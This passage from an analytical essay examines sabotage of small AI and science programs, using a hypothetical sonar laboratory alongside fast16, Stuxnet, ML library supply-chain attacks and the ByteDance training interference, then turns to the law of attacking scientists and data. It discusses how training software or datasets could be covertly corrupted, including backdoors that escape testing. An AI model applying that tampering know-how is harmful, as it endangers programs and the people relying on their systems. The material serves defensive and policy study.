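Listening to 19,500 clips would take about 54 hours, which two people could do in a week. The laboratory could listen to all 1,000 submarine clips in under three hours, so it would not need to rely on chance.

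The calculation assumes that inspectors recognize a bad item when they come across one. Nonsense in a document is obvious, but a real recording with the wrong label sounds normal. Inspectors could check a surface ship's label against its radio messages, but they could check a submarine's label only against secret navy records, which few people may be allowed to see.

A small dataset becomes a disadvantage once a laboratory finds bad data in it. The developer of a language model can delete a million suspicious documents with little effect on the model. If the sonar laboratory deletes 250 of its 1,000 submarine clips, it may have to wait for a submarine to put to sea before it can record replacements. If it can't tell which clips are bad, it may have to stop using them all. Even a false alarm would take time to check.

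A small dataset is usually harder for a saboteur to reach than the text used to train language models, much of which comes from public websites that anyone can edit. The sonar laboratory gets its recordings from its own hydrophones and its navy, so corrupting those recordings would probably require an insider or a break-in.

Many programs depend on shared scientific archives, such as the Protein Data Bank, so bad data could spread widely. But the same data would also mislead the saboteur's own scientists, and because so many people use these archives for different purposes, someone is more likely to notice a structure that makes no sense.

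### Protecting data

Backups are the cheapest defence against data destruction. At 32,000 samples per second and two bytes per sample, Cao and colleagues' 4,521 hours of recordings would take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. The sonar laboratory could keep copies in three cities for less than the price of one good processor.

Yet organizations with far more resources fail to do this. According to *South Korean government learns it needs a backup the hard way* (Jennings-Trace, 2025), a fire in 2025 destroyed over 850 terabytes of South Korean government data that had no backup. Storing data with a cloud company doesn't guarantee a usable copy either. In October 2026, after a ransomware attack on the Japanese company IDC Frontier, *IDCFクラウドのランサム被害、495社のうち194社でバックアップ取り出し可能に 第6報で提供再開* (春夏冬, 2026) reported that the company could retrieve backups for only 194 of 495 affected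 businesses and local governments. A backup offers the most protection when it is kept in a different place and an intruder in the main system can't reach it.

Secret programs have a reason to keep few copies of their data, since each one gives a thief another opportunity. Iran's second copy of its nuclear archive preserved what Mossad had taken in 2018, but it also gave Israel something to attack in 2025. Encryption makes extra copies of digital data safer to keep, because a thief can't read them without the key. The laboratory then has to protect the key from theft and loss.

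Backups help against corruption only if they are older than the damage. A system that copies every change each night will also copy a saboteur's changes, and after a few weeks it may have overwritten the last good version. A laboratory therefore needs to keep old versions that nobody can alter.

A laboratory also needs to know which version of its data to trust. It can keep provenance records that list where each recording came from, who labelled it and who has changed it since. Software can add a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file's contents. If someone alters the recording, its fingerprint will no longer match the one on record. This reveals later tampering but not a recording that was wrong from the start, and it fails if the saboteur can also change the records. Provenance records still limit the damage, because a laboratory that traces bad labels to one person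 or one month does not have to discard everything else.

New measurements can reveal errors that a check of the records would not. The sonar laboratory could ask its navy to send a submarine past the hydrophones at a known time and see whether the detector picks it up. The test needs a new recording because a model can pass on held-out clips from the old collection if the saboteur has corrupted those too.

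Such a test is good at exposing a detector that fails often, but ruling out occasional failure takes many trials. If the detector succeeds in all n independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. After thirty passes, it might still miss almost one submarine in ten. A backdoor could go undetected through any number of trials if none of them included the trigger.

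Some programs can check or replace suspect data with new measurements more easily than others. A protein laboratory that distrusts a measurement can make the protein again and measure it, or pay another laboratory to do so. A program that learns from simulated data has to check the simulator against the real world, since tampering with the simulator's code would corrupt everything it produces. The sonar laboratory can test its detector on its own navy's submarines, but it can't arrange tests on the rival submarines the detector is meant to find. It may have only a few old recordings of those from intelligence sources, and it needs good backups and provenance records most for these recordings because they are the hardest to replace.

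## What can tampering with research software do?

Tampering with research software can make it give wrong answers, and the team using it may then look for the mistake in its own ideas instead of in the software. The clearest known example is fast16, malicious software (malware) that falsified simulations of nuclear explosions, probably in Iran. It is not publicly known whether it delayed a bomb. The known attacks on AI software have been simpler and had other aims. A small AI program can also check its software much more cheaply than a nuclear weapons program can.

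### How fast16 worked

The main parts of fast16 date from 2005, but its name became public only in 2017, when a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked hacking tools that apparently came from the US National Security Agency (NSA). One tool included a list of other programs that NSA operators might find on a computer they had broken into. The instruction for fast16 was to carry on as if they had seen nothing. Researchers at the security company SentinelOne found a copy of fast16 in 2019 but needed years, and eventually help from AI, to work out what it did.

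SentinelOne's *fast16* (April 2026) describes malware that altered certain engineering and physics programs as a computer loaded them, introducing small but systematic errors into their calculations. The malware also spread to other computers on the same network.

The next month, Symantec's *Fast16* confirmed two of the targeted programs, LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, which are commercial packages that engineers use to simulate events such as car crashes and explosions. According to an analysis by the Institute for Science and International Security, reprinted in Homeland Security News Wire's *Fast 16 Malware Aimed at Undermining Proliferant State Nuclear Weapons Programs*, the malware changed results only when the software simulated explosives compressing a material far denser than the metals in ordinary commercial studies. The Institute concludes that the target was a group designing a bomb in which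 explosives squeeze a uranium core.

Engineers run such simulations to find out whether the explosives will squeeze the uranium hard enough to start a runaway chain reaction. Fast16 lowered some of the calculated values, such as the pressure in the core. Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, by the journalist Kim Zetter, concludes that engineers would have believed a sound design was failing. They might have added explosives or changed their equations and still gotten a bad result. Symantec is less certain which way the errors would have misled them. When it tested the altered software, the uranium appeared to compress more than it really would, which could make a bad design look good.

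Accounts of the size of the errors differ too. David Albright, the physicist who founded the Institute, told Zero Day that engineers would probably not have found a reduction of 1 to 5 percent unusual. Symantec found that the reductions could grow much larger as the simulated compression increased. Symantec thinks an expert might have noticed, because fast16 changed single values without changing others that depended on them.

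The victims may have noticed that their results were odd. Fast16 could tamper with up to ten versions of the simulation software, and its makers seem to have added an older version after a newer one. Symantec suggests that the engineers blamed the newer version for the odd results and went back to the older one, and that the attackers then added support for it. If so, the attackers had an ongoing way to learn what was on their victims' computers.

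### Why a second computer gave the same answer

A team that doubts a result often repeats the calculation on another machine. Because fast16 spread through the network, the second machine would give the same wrong answer, as one of the SentinelOne researchers explained to Fountain (2026) in *Researchers find malware that may have aimed to slow down Iran's nuclear program*.

Agreement between computers is good evidence only if they are unlikely to go wrong together. Suppose each computer has a probability e of giving a wrong result because of its own faults, and there is a probability q that something has corrupted every computer on the network. The chance that all n computers are wrong is

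q + (1 − q)eⁿ.

If e is 1% and q is 0.1%, the chance is 1.1% with one computer, 0.11% with two and just over 0.1% with three. The third computer barely helps because adding computers to the same network can't bring the chance below q. Once a saboteur has infected the whole network, q is 1 and agreement between the machines is no evidence that their result is correct.

Switching programs might not have helped either, since fast16 could tamper with both LS-DYNA and AUTODYN. The engineers also had little reason to suspect an attack. A Symantec researcher told Zero Day that people still mostly trusted computers in 2005.

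### What remains unknown about fast16

Nobody has admitted making fast16. The CIA and the NSA declined to comment to Fountain, and the Israeli military did not reply. Schneier on Security's *Fast16 Malware* (2026) describes it as probably American, while Zero Day's view is that the United States, Israel or another ally was responsible. The entry in the leaked tool suggests that NSA operators were supposed to leave fast16 undisturbed, but it doesn't prove that the NSA made it.

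The location of the victims is also uncertain. Iran is the most likely target because it was working on this type of bomb and its scientists used both programs. Albright can't rule out North Korea or possibly Syria. Someone uploaded the only known copy to a public website in 2017, so it is weak evidence of where the attackers used it.

Albright thinks fast16 could have been very disruptive, wasting the engineers' time and lowering their morale, but nobody has published records of what it did. Even if Iran was the target, the weapons program may have been too small by 2005 for the attack to matter much. American intelligence concluded in 2007 that Iran had stopped its weapons work in 2003. Israeli and German intelligence agreed but believed Iran had restarted it in 2005. Albright thinks the work resumed on a much smaller scale, with computer simulations but no physical tests.

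Any delay to the bomb also depends on whether enrichment or warhead design was the slower task. In August 2005 Iran was only announcing plans to start enrichment at Natanz, its main enrichment plant. If enrichment was going to take longer than designing a warhead, engineers could have wasted a year on false simulations without delaying the bomb.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet damaged machines rather than calculations, making centrifuges break down while the operators saw normal readings. According to Zetter, fast16 instead made sound work look faulty. Zero Day attributes Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, and reports that a Dutch agent secretly installed it at Natanz in 2007.

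Outsiders can count broken centrifuges more easily than they can measure lost time. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) estimated that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. Iran's centrifuges often broke, but usually in smaller numbers. In a second study, covered in Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011), they estimated that Natanz had 9,000 centrifuges in total. They concluded that Stuxnet had delayed the centrifuge program in 2010 and slowed its expansion, but had not delayed the build-up of low-enriched uranium.

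A rough calculation may explain why the sabotage hardly affected the uranium stock. If all 9,000 centrifuges would otherwise have worked equally well, and Iran took six months to replace the 1,000 it lost, the plant would have lost a ninth of six months' output, or about three weeks' worth. This estimate leaves out the time Iran spent looking for the cause and any delay in installing additional centrifuges.

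American officials thought the effect was much larger. In 2012 the *New York Times* reported that the Obama administration's internal estimates put the setback at 18 months to two years. Those officials worked for a government involved in the attack, and they may have counted the slower expansion as well as the broken machines.

In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, Barzashka (2013) considers the evidence that Stuxnet had any effect circumstantial and inconclusive, and suggests that it may even have helped Iran. She grants that enrichment might have grown faster without Stuxnet, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran’s nuclear program?*. But she argues that the attack taught Iran to protect its facilities better, while the rest of the world relaxed because it believed the program had been seriously set back.

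Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew almost tenfold between 2008 and 2013, from 839 to 8,271 kilograms, according to the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank. Stuxnet therefore didn't stop enrichment for good, but it may have delayed it, since nobody knows how much uranium Iran would have had without the attack. A delay of a few months in 2010 fits the evidence best. The case for a delay of one or two years depends on estimates that outsiders can't check.

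Stuxnet may also have slowed Iran down after its discovery. Zero Day reports that it made engineers suspect sabotage whenever they had a technical problem. Looking for malware takes time even when there is none.

### Tampering with AI software

An attacker could do something similar to the sonar laboratory described earlier by tampering with its training software so that every model comes out slightly worse than it should. The researchers would probably blame their own design, because disappointing models are common in AI research.

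Small losses are also hard to distinguish from chance. If a detector labels about 90% of 1,000 test clips correctly, its score will typically vary by

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000),

or about one percentage point, depending on which clips happen to be in the test. A loss of one point would therefore not stand out, though a loss of five points probably would.

A laboratory that took six months to find the tampering could retrain its model within days, but its researchers would also have to reconsider every design they had rejected in those six months. Cheap computing power shortens the retraining but doesn't recover the researchers' lost time. A hidden attack on software could therefore delay a small program for much longer than the loss of its processors, which usually delays it by days or weeks.

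Deliberate interference with AI training has happened at least once. In October 2024 ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern in August for maliciously interfering with the training of a model. Social media posts claimed that the interference had affected more than 8,000 processors and cost tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called these claims seriously exaggerated and said that its commercial services and large language models were not affected. The company had an interest in playing down the damage, and there are no independent figures.

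The ByteDance case involved an employee, not a foreign state. It shows that even a junior insider can disrupt training at a large developer, and that the developer can find out. A single detected case can't show how often such interference goes unnoticed.

Outside attackers have reached AI developers through shared software. Researchers around the world use PyTorch to build and train models. For about five days in December 2022, people who installed an early test version of it also installed malicious code that copied private files from their computers. In December 2024, attackers put code for mining cryptocurrency into several official releases of Ultralytics, a popular library for recognizing objects in images.

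One attack took private files and the other took computing power, and neither was aimed at ruining a rival's research. But both put hostile code on computers where people develop AI, and a saboteur with the same access might have altered research results instead. Tampering with shared software is still a poor way to stop one secret program, because thousands of users might notice something wrong and the target laboratory might never install the corrupted version.

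### Harm to other users

Errors in shared software can affect people unconnected to the target. SentinelOne's first list of programs that fast16 might have altered included two with mainly civilian uses, PKPM and MOHID. Security Affairs' *Fast16* describes PKPM as a Chinese package for designing buildings and checking their earthquake resistance, and MOHID as a model of coastal waters. An engineer who relied on false results from PKPM could approve a building that was too weak.

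Fast16 probably did not cause such harm. Symantec did not confirm either program as a target, although it says some of the malware's changes could have been meant for software it hasn't identified. The changes it did identify affected only simulations that resemble a nuclear weapon, so they would not have altered the results of a car crash simulation. Fast16's makers also designed it to stay inside the victim's network.

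Stuxnet's makers did not fully contain it. It infected more than 60,000 computers in Iran and many other countries, and people discovered it after it crashed machines outside Natanz. Even a carefully targeted attack can therefore harm people it was not meant to reach.

AI software would make such careful targeting harder. Hardly anyone outside a weapons program simulates uranium under extreme compression, so the makers of fast16 could reliably avoid affecting other users. But training a submarine detector involves much the same calculations as training a model to find tumours in medical scans, and a saboteur who corrupted a shared library could easily spoil both. Tampering with the sonar laboratory's own code would put fewer outsiders at risk, but the saboteur would first have to get into the laboratory.

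### When a corrupted system goes into use

Sabotage meant only to delay a program can have worse effects if nobody discovers it before the system goes into use. SentinelOne warns that errors like those caused by fast16 could contribute to catastrophic damage. Albright doubts this would have happened in a weapons program, because he thinks the engineers would have noticed their bad results and become frustrated long before they built anything.

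An AI program may be less protected against tampering, because a model can do well in most tests and still fail in a situation the tests left out. A corrupted sonar detector might miss submarines, which could suit the saboteur, but it might also mistake a fishing boat for a submarine during a crisis, which neither side would want. The saboteur can't easily correct the fault without revealing the sabotage.

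The risk depends on how thoroughly people test the software or its results before relying on them. A laboratory that designs proteins normally makes and measures them before anyone relies on them, so it would probably catch a false prediction at that stage, after wasting some experiments. But a navy might start using a detector after only a few dozen trials at sea, which are too few to rule out occasional failures.

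### Defences

SentinelOne says that repeating a calculation on a separate system would have foiled fast16. This check can fail if the second system shares the first one's network, administrators and copies of the software, because it can then have the same faults.

The sonar laboratory's program is small enough to retrain easily as an independent check. The laboratory could keep a spare chip in another building, off the network, with software from a different source. Even without tampering, two training runs rarely produce identical weights, because the order of the examples and small rounding differences affect the outcome. The laboratory would therefore compare the two models' performance, and might need several runs of each to detect a small difference. Repeating the full training of Evo 2, the large genome model, would have occupied about 2,000 processors for another month or more, so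 its developers could more realistically repeat only a small part.

Developers can also protect a program by signing it digitally, which lets a user's computer check that the program came from them and that nobody has changed it since. Symantec advises organizations to look for unsigned or unfamiliar drivers, the low-level software that connects an operating system to its equipment, and to block programs they have not approved. These checks could have exposed fast16, which included its own driver. Checking only the simulation software's signature might have missed it, because fast16 altered that software as it loaded and left the stored copy unchanged.

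A signature can't show that the developer's own work is safe. The attackers who corrupted Ultralytics got their code into official releases, so users who trusted the publisher received it. Signatures also do little against an insider with permission to change the laboratory's code. A second person can review each change, but in a team of three the reviewer may not understand that part of the code.

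Ordinary security software may also have offered some protection. Fast16 was built not to install itself on a computer that had any of 18 common security products, presumably because its makers would rather lose a target than risk discovery. More recent attackers may be better at evading such products. The one known copy of fast16 sat in a public collection for years, and almost none of the scanners there flagged it.

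Experiments are the hardest checks for malware to falsify, because malware on a laboratory's computers can't change what happens in the sea or in a test tube. If Albright is right that Iran was relying on simulation alone, it had given up the check most likely to reveal fast16, though a full test of a nuclear weapon would have been impossible to keep secret. The sonar laboratory can test its detector at sea, but it should record the results by hand or on separate equipment, since software that has corrupted the detector could corrupt the results too.

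The experiment also has to resemble the work that matters. An engineer who checked an infected copy of LS-DYNA against a real car crash would have found nothing wrong, because fast16 did not alter such simulations. A detector that recognizes the laboratory's own submarines in calm water may fail on a rival's submarine in a storm. The laboratory would have to rely mainly on recomputation and on keeping its software free of tampering for rival submarines.

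## Is it lawful to attack scientists, data or software?

Whether a state may lawfully attack scientists, data or software depends mostly on whether it is in an armed conflict with the state they belong to. In peacetime, international law forbids killing another state's scientists merely because their work might one day be dangerous. In an armed conflict, a state may attack the other side's armed forces and military property, but lawyers disagree about whether it may ever attack a civilian scientist. They also disagree about whether the law protects data from deletion.

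### When an armed conflict exists

According to Just Security's *Expert Q&A*, a guide by legal scholars to the 2026 war in Iran, the Geneva Conventions of 1949 treat any hostilities between states as an international armed conflict, whatever governments call the fighting and even if one state denies there is a conflict. The war in Iran clearly qualifies.

Israel's attack of 13 June 2025 is a harder case, because it opened the fighting. Mary Ellen O'Connell, a law professor at Notre Dame, told Mekay (2025), in *Airstrikes on Iran*, that armed conflict means an exchange of organized fighting and that there was none when Israel struck. Some defenders of the attack reply that the two countries were already in conflict. Aaron Dumont and Kai Budelmann, legal researchers in Bochum, instead apply the "first shot" doctrine in Völkerrechtsblog's *Beyond the Reactor* (2025), under which the law of armed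 conflict covers a war from its opening attack.

A state cannot turn a murder into a lawful attack by making it the first act of a war, because the rules on whether a state may use force are separate from the rules on how it must fight. A state that starts an unlawful war and kills only soldiers may obey every rule on fighting, but it has still broken the ban on force.

Israel and Iran were not openly fighting at the time of the killings of 2010 to 2012 or when Mohsen Fakhrizadeh was killed in 2020, so peacetime rules most naturally apply to these killings.

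### The rules in peacetime

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter bans the use of force against another state. The main exceptions are self-defence and force that the Security Council has authorized. O'Connell thinks self-defence never covers an attack that has not begun. Federica D'Alessandra of the International Bar Association told Mekay that a state may act earlier if an attack is imminent and its response is necessary and proportionate. The state must then give enough information to support its claim.

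Preventive sabotage that involves force is unlawful on either view, because by definition no attack is imminent. Suppose a state learns that the sonar laboratory will have a working submarine detector in two years. The state may fear for its missile submarines, but developing a detector is not an armed attack, so it could not lawfully bomb the laboratory's processors or kill its staff. In June 2025 Israel and the United States argued that they had a last opportunity to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. That argument is controversial even for a bomb, and it is weaker for a detector, which can't destroy anything by itself.

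Human rights law also protects individual scientists. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids arbitrary killing. Outside armed conflict, officials may kill intentionally only when they have no other way to protect life from an imminent threat. A researcher asleep at home poses no such threat, nor does an officer in a weapons laboratory in peacetime. The United States has long argued that the Covenant does not bind a state acting abroad. Even if it is right, the ban on force and the murder laws of the country where the killing takes place still apply.

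The rules on damaging data are less clear. Many states accept that a cyber operation can count as force if its effects resemble those of a physical attack. Stuxnet, which broke centrifuges, comes much closer to this than fast16, which only falsified simulations. An operation that falls short of force may still break the ban on intervention, which forbids coercing a state in matters it is free to decide for itself. It may also violate the state's sovereignty, but governments disagree about this. France considers a state's cyberattack on French computer systems a breach of sovereignty, while Britain denies that sovereignty is a separate rule for cyber operations. Kozyulin (2026) argues that differences over sovereignty and attribution also make it harder for states to agree on how the wartime rules apply to cyber operations.

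A rival that deleted the only copy of the sonar recordings to force the laboratory to give up could well breach the ban on intervention. If it only copied them, that would be espionage, which international law does not generally forbid. In peacetime, violence against people or processors is clearly unlawful, but a government could at least argue that deleting files was lawful. A state that cares about the law therefore has a reason to target data and software instead. The people who deleted the files could still be prosecuted for computer crime.

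### The American ban on assassination

American presidents have banned assassination by executive order since 1976. The current order, issued by Ronald Reagan in 1981, covers government employees and anyone acting on the government's behalf, but it does not define assassination. Hays Parks, a US Army lawyer, tried to clarify the term in *Memorandum of Law* (Parks, 1989), which he wrote for a revision of the Army's manual on the law of war. He described assassination in general as the murder of a chosen person for political purposes.

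Selective quotation can make the memorandum seem either to forbid killing scientists or to permit it. Parks wrote that in peacetime, private citizens and public figures are entitled to immunity from intentional violence by another country's agents or armed forces. International law would forbid assassinating them even without the executive order. He allowed an exception for self-defence against an actual, imminent or continuing threat, but his historical examples involve pirates, guerrilla leaders and terrorists, not scientists.

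Parks discussed scientists only in the context of conventional war. He asked which civilians a state may treat as combatants, and acknowledged that experts disagreed and no treaty settled the question. As a rule of thumb, he considered a civilian more likely to be a lawful target if the government exempted that person from military service because their civilian job was more valuable to the war effort. His main example was a scientist in a key position in a vital weapons program. More than 90% of the people on the American atomic bomb project in the Second World War were civilians, and Parks thought the project was important enough to make them lawful targets.

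Exemption from military service is a poor test by itself, because wartime governments have also exempted farmers and coal miners. Parks offered it only as an indication, and his example is much narrower than the rule.

Parks also stated that the memorandum was not a statement of policy. Dumont and Budelmann attribute to the United States the view that key weapons scientists are "quasi-combatants". Parks used that word, but he was observing that governments had usually decided which civilians to attack as a matter of policy rather than law. The memorandum is therefore good evidence of how an influential military lawyer reasoned, but weaker evidence of what the United States considers lawful.

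### When civilians lose their protection

During an armed conflict, the principle of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. A state may attack members of the enemy's armed forces at any time, whatever their duties, unless they have surrendered, are prisoners or are too badly wounded to fight. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. This rule appears in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that Israel, Iran and the United States have not joined. Most lawyers think its main targeting rules still bind them as customary law, which comes from the general practice of states.

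The treaty does not define direct participation. The International Committee of the Red Cross, or ICRC, held five years of meetings with experts and in 2009 issued its own guidance, because the experts could not agree on several points. The guidance has three tests, and a civilian's act must meet all of them:

- Threshold of harm: the act is likely to harm a side's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or objects that the law protects from attack.
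- Direct causation: the act causes this harm in one step, or is an integral part of a specific military operation that does.
- Link to the conflict: the purpose of the act is to support one side by harming the other. Lawyers call this "belligerent nexus".

Direct causation is usually the hardest criterion to apply to scientists. The ICRC considers weapons research and design indirect, because they only build up a side's capacity to do harm. Similarly, it considers a civilian who drives ammunition to a firing position at the front to be almost certainly taking a direct part in hostilities, but not one who drives it from a factory to a port. The truck is a lawful target on both journeys, but on the way to the port the attacker has to count the driver's probable death as harm to a civilian.

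Civilians do not take a direct part in the fighting merely because the harm could not happen without their work. An army can't fight without food, for example, but the people who supply the food do not take a direct part. The ICRC notes in a footnote that some experts questioned whether a civilian would remain protected if their expertise could decide the outcome of a war, as with nuclear weapons experts in the Second World War.

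### The dispute over June 2025

In the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Scientists and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2025), Michael Schmitt, a law professor who took part in the ICRC's meetings, applied the ICRC's tests to nuclear scientists. He assumed for the sake of argument that the scientists were important to developing a nuclear weapon quickly.

On that assumption, he thinks their work clearly meets the threshold of harm, because even an unused nuclear weapon would force Iran's enemies to avoid operations that might provoke its use. The link to the conflict exists if a scientist works on a weapons program, even under compulsion, but not merely because a scientist's research turns out to be useful to one.

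Schmitt rejects the ICRC's requirement that harm follow in one step. He asks instead whether a person performs an indispensable function in an uninterrupted process of defeating the enemy. He compares nuclear scientists with people who assemble roadside bombs, whom the ICRC also considers indirect participants. Experts with military experience had objected strongly to that classification in the meetings, because insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan often assembled such bombs close to where they would soon use them. In doubtful cases, Schmitt would lean towards finding direct participation, partly because this would give civilians a reason to stay away from the fighting. On the public evidence, he leaned towards considering the Israeli attacks lawful, but said he did not have enough facts to decide.

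Dumont and Budelmann conclude that the scientists remained civilians and that killing them deliberately was a war crime. They accept that some scientists, such as Fakhrizadeh, had belonged to the armed forces or a similar body, but they found no confirmation that those killed in June 2025 had. If those scientists were civilians, their deaths could be lawful only as a side effect of attacks on military objectives. Israel would also have to show that the expected civilian deaths were not excessive and that it had taken all feasible precautions.

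The ICRC's text supports Dumont and Budelmann on causation. It rejects both an indispensable contribution and an unbroken chain of events as sufficient, and those are the two main elements of Schmitt's test. But Dumont and Budelmann go too far when they describe an "overwhelming consensus" among experts. The ICRC's footnote shows that the experts had doubts about exceptional cases, and Schmitt remembers fair support for the idea that not all weapons are equal. The guidance is also not a treaty, so states are free to reject its interpretation.

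People who assemble roadside bombs expect someone to use them soon, but American intelligence judged before the war that Iran was not actively building a nuclear weapon. If that judgment was right, Schmitt's comparison of the scientists to bomb makers largely fails. D'Alessandra told Mekay that the scientists were lawful targets if Iran was actively pursuing a weapon and their work was essential to it, and that attacking them was otherwise unlawful.

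Timing also matters, because Israel killed some of the scientists at home. Under the ICRC's guidance, civilians lose protection only while they carry out specific hostile acts, and regain it in between. Schmitt prefers the view in the US military's manual, which gives less protection to people who participate repeatedly. Under either view, the relatives who died with the scientists were civilians, and Israel had to take their likely deaths into account before each attack.

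### Three people in a war

Suppose the state that owns the sonar laboratory is at war, and one of the laboratory's researchers is a naval officer. The enemy may attack her at any time, including at home, because she belongs to the armed forces. This is true whether she designs neural networks or repairs hydrophones, so the tests for direct participation don't apply. The attacker must still avoid excessive harm to her family and neighbours.

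Her colleague, a civilian engineer, spends the night adapting the detector to recordings of a particular submarine that the navy is hunting, so that a waiting ship can attack it. His work is likely to harm the enemy and is meant to help his own side. It is also probably an integral part of a specific operation, much like analysing intelligence and sending it to attacking forces, which the ICRC considers direct participation. He would therefore lose his protection while he did this work.

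If he is instead preparing a general update that the whole fleet will install next month, the ICRC would probably treat this as weapons design, and he would keep his protection. Under Schmitt's approach, he might lose it if the update was indispensable to the fighting. An attacker who saw him at his computer could hardly tell which of the two jobs he was doing.

A university researcher elsewhere maintains a public collection of ship recordings, which the navy has downloaded. Her work may have improved the detector, but she remains a civilian under the ICRC's tests because supplying data that anyone can use does not directly cause harm and is not meant to help one side. Schmitt would almost certainly agree, because he excludes research that just happens to be useful to a weapons program.

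Most people in specialized AI programs are more like the university researcher, or the engineer preparing a general update, than the engineer helping to hunt a submarine. Few have the decisive expertise that made experts unsure whether nuclear scientists could be attacked. The law therefore rarely allows a state to attack civilian AI researchers, even in a war.

### When a university or server is a military objective

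An object, such as a building or a piece of equipment, is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or disabling it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Dumont and Budelmann explain that an object is legally presumed to be civilian in case of doubt.

A laboratory can therefore be a lawful target even if the civilians who work there are not. The attacker must weigh their expected deaths against the military advantage and take precautions to spare them, such as striking when the building is empty. This makes it easier to justify destroying a weapons laboratory's equipment than killing its civilian researchers at home.

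A university is normally civilian, but it can lose its protection. Janina Dill, a professor of global security at Oxford, told CNN, in a report carried by Egypt Independent, that storing weapons or planning attacks in a university building could make it a legitimate target. Whether research can also remove protection is more controversial. Qaiumzadeh and Gordafarid (2026) argue in *Universities are not military targets* that dual-use research, which has both civilian and military applications, never does. They think protection depends only on whether the university is directly participating in military operations.

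However, direct participation is the test only for people, and the test for objects is easier to meet. A university laboratory that developed weapons for an army at war could plausibly be making an effective contribution to military action. But Qaiumzadeh and Gordafarid insist, with good reason, that a possible military application is not enough. Armed forces in rich countries fund university research in mathematics, computer science and biology, so if a possible application were enough, almost every major research university would be a target.

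The strike on Sharif University's information technology centre is hard to judge because nobody has published good evidence of what the military was doing there in April 2026. Past military work would not settle the matter. The Just Security guide points out that a building becomes civilian again once the armed forces stop using it, if nothing suggests that they will return. The university's president later suggested that the motive was retaliation, but that would not justify the strike either, because the law forbids reprisals for revenge or punishment. It allows reprisals, if at all, only under strict conditions and as a last resort to make the enemy stop its own violations.

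Commercial servers raise similar problems. On 2 March 2026, Iranian drones struck an American company's data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, causing outages that affected banks. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards accused the centres of supporting enemy military and intelligence activities. If true, that could be a valid reason for striking them. *Bombing Clouds* (2026), an analysis by the Swiss-based foundation ICT4Peace, says a data centre becomes a serious candidate for classification as a military objective if it materially supports military planning or AI-assisted targeting. But the public record does not establish that the centres Iran struck provided such support.

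Many organizations may share one server building, as they did at Sharif. Dumont and Budelmann note that the Israeli military reportedly regarded Iran's nuclear sites as purely military. Under that approach, an attacker would not count damage inside a mixed-use building as civilian harm. Critics reply that some parts of such a site and some of the people in it remain civilian. Counting them could make the expected civilian harm excessive and the attack unlawful.

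The law also judges attacks one at a time. Opinio Juris' *Scholasticide* (2026) argues that this misses the collective harm of destroying a country's academic life. A series of strikes could end research in a whole field even if each strike is legally defensible on its own. But no treaty makes "scholasticide" a crime, so this is an argument for changing the law or its interpretation.

### Are data an "object"?

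A missile that destroys a server destroys an object, but it is legally unclear whether malware that deletes the server's files and leaves it working does too. The best-known answer comes from the Tallinn Manual, a study by international legal experts for the CCDCOE, a cyber defence centre associated with NATO. According to the centre's *Military objectives*, most of the experts thought that data were not an object, because an object is visible and tangible. Critics reply that people can alter and destroy data as they can other objects. Schmitt (2015), who edited the manual, defended the majority's position against them.

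*International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations* (Biggio and Kastelic, 2026), a study from the UN's disarmament research institute, found only 11 states with a published position on whether data is an object. Seven, including France, Germany and Costa Rica, take the broader view that it is. Israel and Denmark disagree, and two states think the question needs more study. Seven states are far too few to establish a rule for the whole world.

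States also disagree about which cyber operations count as attacks, and most of the rules that protect civilians in war apply only to attacks. Of the 24 states that mention the issue, six broadly require physical harm, and 12 accept that an operation can be an attack without such harm, for example if it stops a system from working. The other six have not taken a clear position. The table applies the narrowest and broadest combinations of these views to sabotage during a war.

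| Act of sabotage | Narrow view: data are not objects, and an attack requires physical harm | Broad view: data are objects, and deleting or corrupting them can be an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting the navy's sonar recordings | Not an attack | An attack, lawful if the recordings are a military objective and civilian harm is not excessive |
| Deleting a university's files on fish populations | Not an attack | An unlawful attack on a civilian object |
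| Corrupting a software library that hospitals and navies share | An attack only if physical harm is foreseeable | Probably an indiscriminate attack, and so unlawful |
| Making a detector mistake fishing boats for submarines | An attack if deaths are foreseeable | An attack |

The narrow view still leaves some protection. Commanders must take constant care to spare civilians in all military operations, and Biggio and Kastelic note that Israel and Denmark would treat an operation against data as an attack if it would foreseeably harm people or physical objects. The rules on attacks would therefore still apply to a saboteur who corrupted a medical model if the corruption would foreseeably harm patients. But the narrow view gives little protection to research data whose loss would set back civilian science without injuring anyone. The ICRC sees a serious gap if essential civilian data, such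 as medical and tax records, lacks the protection that civilian objects have. Most research datasets are not essential in that sense, so even a rule that closed this gap might not cover them.

The broad view could also require a state to attack data instead of hardware. Under Additional Protocol I, an attacker who can choose between military objectives that offer a similar advantage must choose the one that puts civilians in least danger. If deleting the sonar recordings would stop the program as effectively as bombing the naval institute, the attacker might have to delete them. This duty would not apply if the recordings were well backed up, because deleting them would no longer offer a similar advantage.

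## Can such sabotage be morally justified?

Some philosophers think a weapons scientist can lose the moral right not to be killed, but their argument depends on conditions that a specialized AI program would almost never meet. Damaging data or code is usually easier to justify, but secretly corrupting any that outsiders rely on could lead to more deaths than killing a scientist would.

### The case for killing a weapons scientist

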